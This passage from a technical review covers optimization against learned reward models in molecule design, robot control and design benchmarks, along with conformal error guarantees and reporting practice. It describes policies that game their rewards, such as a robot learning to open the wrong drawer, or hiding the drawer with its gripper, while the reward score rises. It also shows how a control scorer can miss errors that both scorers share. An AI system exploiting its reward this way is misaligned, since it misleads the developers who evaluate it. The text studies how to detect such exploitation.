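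If the search finds molecules that really are active, all three scores should rise. If only the optimization model's score rises, the search may be exploiting quirks of that model or its data. On three targets, the optimization score kept rising while the control scores lagged far behind, and some fell. Renz and colleagues proposed stopping when the control scores stop rising. The drawback is that this method leaves only half of the labels for training the model that guides the search.

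Langevin and colleagues object that the gap between optimization and control scores might exist before any search. They set aside a tenth of the molecules, added close chemical variants, and scored the expanded set with all three classifiers. For one target, the molecules with the highest optimization scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2. A search that found more molecules like these would show the same gap without exploiting anything new. They calculated the range of control scores to expect at each optimization score, and the control scores during the search never fell below that range.

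They also built two tasks on which the classifiers agreed from the start, one by giving both halves similar molecules and the other by making the classifiers less prone to fit noise. The gap nearly disappeared on both tasks. But they also started the searches from molecules like those in the training data, which Renz and colleagues hadn't done, so agreement between the classifiers may not be the whole explanation.

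The reply affects how to interpret a gap more than how to respond to it. The optimization score was far too high for the molecules it ranked best, whether the cause was the search or the small dataset (one target had only 40 active molecules). A developer should therefore measure the gap on held-out examples first, and treat it as a sign of exploitation only if it grows beyond what those examples predict at the same score. A gap that exists from the start is a reason to improve the reward model before optimizing.

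The absence of a gap is weaker evidence. Even when the classifiers gave similar scores, some of the designed molecules were chemically implausible, with long chains of sulfur atoms or the same ring repeated many times. All three were trained on the same kind of data, and none had learned to reject such structures.

In the drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues scored every policy with Robometer, including those trained on another reward, which is close to a two-scorer test for visual rewards.

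| Reward used in training | Change in Robometer's mean score | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | +0.057 | +11.6 points |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +0.062 | +1.6 points |

Robometer's score rose by almost the same amount in both cases. A developer who trained on RoboReward-8B and used Robometer as the control would have seen a reassuring rise while the robot learned to open the wrong drawer. Like the ensembles described earlier, the test can't detect errors that both scorers share. A small classifier trained on labeled executions of the task would be a better control here than a second general-purpose model.

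### When a benchmark's ground truth is a model

Benchmarks for design methods often have the same weakness. The most widely used collection of offline design tasks is Design-Bench, which Trabucco and others released in 2022. Its robot-body tasks run a simulator, and its 8-letter DNA task looks up real measurements, which exist for all 65,536 possible sequences. But nobody makes the superconductors or fluorescent proteins that methods propose. Learned models score them instead, using a random forest fitted to measured materials for the superconductors and a neural network fitted to measured proteins for the proteins.

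A learned evaluator may be unable to represent the true function, and it may repeat the surrogate's errors because both learned from the same measurements. A method can then score well by finding designs that both models overrate. This makes the ordinary surrogate's lead over the conservative model on superconductors, reported earlier, ambiguous. But the ordinary surrogate also did better on the 8-letter DNA task, where the ground truth is exact, so the finding that conservative training doesn't always help still stands.

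The evaluator may also have a ceiling. On the protein task, the best design from every method compared earlier scored 0.864. This exact tie probably comes from the network that scored the designs, and it means the task can't show which method is best.

Mathematical test functions don't need a learned evaluator, because anyone can calculate the true value of any design. Kim and colleagues point out that these functions are often too smooth to be realistic. For example, changing a single amino acid can abruptly alter a protein's properties, and most possible sequences don't work at all. Developers of design methods therefore often have to choose between a realistic task with an uncertain ground truth and an artificial task with an exact one.

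BRAID's evaluation shows how hard it is to find a learned model that can be trusted as ground truth. For DNA and RNA, Uehara and colleagues randomly split the measurements, then trained the evaluator on one part and the surrogate on data from the other. This resembles the two-scorer test with a stronger second scorer, and it has the same limitation.

For images, they started with a published model that predicts aesthetic quality. It gave high scores even when a tuned generator produced almost identical images for every prompt, so they added the object check described earlier. The check was accurate in their tests, but it would still accept a generator that draws the same cat for every cat prompt. They could notice the original problem by looking at the images, but looking at a DNA sequence would not show that its evaluator had scored it too highly.

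A single summary measure can miss a weakness even when the ground truth is exact. *The Offline-Frontier Shift* (Holly, Silber and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for problems with several competing design goals. On one test problem, the best generative method and the best evolutionary method tied on the usual measure, the volume of possible outcomes that the proposed designs improve on. But the generative method's designs were on average 0.40 away from the best achievable trade-offs, compared with 0.25 for the evolutionary method's.

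### Error guarantees for designed inputs

*Conformal prediction* puts a range around a model's prediction and guarantees how often it will contain the true value. In its simplest form, a developer takes labeled examples that the model didn't train on and measures the size of the model's error on each. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the developer takes the 90th smallest error and extends the range by that amount above and below each new prediction. The range then contains the true value at least 90% of the time, even if the model is bad, though a bad model produces wide ranges.

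This guarantee requires the new example to come from the same distribution as the labeled ones, but optimization changes the distribution. If the developer knows how much more likely the optimizer is than the original process to produce each example, weighting the errors by this density ratio restores the guarantee. The weighted calculation also includes the new example and treats its error as infinite. Suppose the 99 labeled examples each have a weight of 1 and the new one has a weight of 20. The new one then has 20/119, or about 17%, of the total weight. Since that exceeds the permitted 10%, the range becomes infinitely wide. For an input this unlike the labeled data, the range is valid but provides no useful information.

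The surrogate's training data also influence which designs the search proposes, so a new design isn't independent of those data. In 2022, Fannjiang and colleagues extended conformal prediction to this situation, which they call feedback covariate shift. For each possible value of the new design, their method calculates how likely the search would have been to propose each old example if that example had been the new one. This can require retraining the surrogate many times, though some simple models allow shortcuts. The simpler weighted method is enough if a separate set of labeled examples is kept out of the surrogate's training.

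The guarantee holds for any surrogate and any number of examples. It assumes that the original examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the density ratios are known, and that a given design has the same distribution of measured values before and after optimization. The 90% coverage is an average over repeated experiments, so coverage for an individual design can be lower. If someone picks the most promising of many designs after seeing their ranges, the guarantee no longer applies to that design.

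In 2025, Fannjiang and Park turned to a question closer to choosing a stopping point: which of several design algorithms or settings will produce enough good designs? The user sets a criterion, such as at least 10% of the designs exceeding some value. For each setting, the method estimates the success rate as

share of designs predicted to succeed + weighted average of (actual success − predicted success) on held-out labeled examples,

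where the weights are again density ratios. If the surrogate predicts that 40% of the designs will succeed, and the held-out examples show that such predictions are 15 points too high, the estimate is 25%.

The method then tests whether each setting meets the criterion, and makes each test stricter as the number of settings grows. With 20 settings and a permitted error of 10%, each test allows an error of 0.5%. If the density ratios are known, there is at least a 90% chance that every setting the method selects meets the criterion, though it may select none. The settings could be different values of β or different numbers of training steps, so in principle the method could be used to decide when to stop optimizing, with the same guarantee.

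### Whether a policy's executions meet the assumptions

These assumptions fit best-of-*n* selection fairly well because the policy doesn't change, its attempts can be independent, and the density ratio follows from the formula given earlier. An execution that outscores a fraction *u* of the others has weight *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. With 512 labeled executions, the effective sample size is about 62 for choosing among 16 candidates and about 10 for choosing among 100. A developer could therefore forecast the success rate for 16 candidates from existing labels, if the labeled and new executions start from the same range of scenes.

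Training fits less well. For a robot policy, the density ratio of an execution is the product of the ratios for all its decisions, because training doesn't change the physics, which cancels out. In the drawer experiments, each execution involves 75 decisions with 5 denoising steps each, and Luo and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of about 0.01 per step in each update. If an update reached that target, the divergence for a whole execution would be about 3.75, making a typical execution roughly 43 times as likely as before after just one of 40 rounds. The labels from the initial policy would soon carry almost no information about the trained one.

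The third assumption can also fail when the input is a video, as in the earlier example of a policy that learns to hide the drawer with its gripper. The assumption holds for the simulator's full state, but not for what the camera records.

If running the trained policy is safe and affordable, measuring its success rate directly is simpler. With 200 labeled executions and a success rate near 30%, the 95% interval extends about 6 percentage points either way, and computing it requires no density ratios. Conformal methods are more useful when each trial is expensive or dangerous, as in protein design, and the search has stayed close to the labeled data.

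### What to report

The drawer study is a good model for reporting an optimization experiment, and its four main elements would suit most work on visual rewards.

Outcome labels should come from a source other than the reward model or a closely related model. Where a simulator is available, its state is the best source. Otherwise, people can judge the videos using criteria fixed in advance, without knowing which policy or generator produced them. The report should plot these labels alongside the reward model's score and state how many were used to choose checkpoints or settings, since those labels can't also provide an unbiased final result.

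Second, each important kind of failure should have its own rate, measured before and after training. Side effects should be counted even when the task succeeds. Luo and colleagues counted how often the robot opened the wrong drawer, whether or not it also opened the right one. This rate rose by 15.7 points, while the rate for wrong-object failures alone rose by 10.9. For a video generator, the failures might include videos that barely move, omit the subject or hide the moment of contact.

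Third, the experiment needs several independent training runs, with each run's result reported. More test executions from a single run can't be used to measure how much the outcome depends on the random seed. The first drawer comparison had five runs with each reward, and those ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. The actual division gave the largest possible difference in wrong-object failures, so a permutation test gives a two-sided *p*-value of 2/252, or 0.008. With three runs per reward, the smallest possible value is 2/20, or 0.1, so even a perfect separation would be weak evidence by this test. A value below 0.05 requires at least four runs per reward.

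Fourth, the evaluation should include a control policy trained on the ground-truth reward, with the same starting policy, algorithm and amount of training, to separate the reward model's effect from the task's. A person can supply this reward on a real robot, as in the RoboReward experiments, and a fixed rule can supply it for generated mazes. Where no ground-truth reward is practical during training, as with most generated video, researchers can still compare several learned rewards under the same conditions, but they should not attribute a failure to one reward model if all of them produce it.
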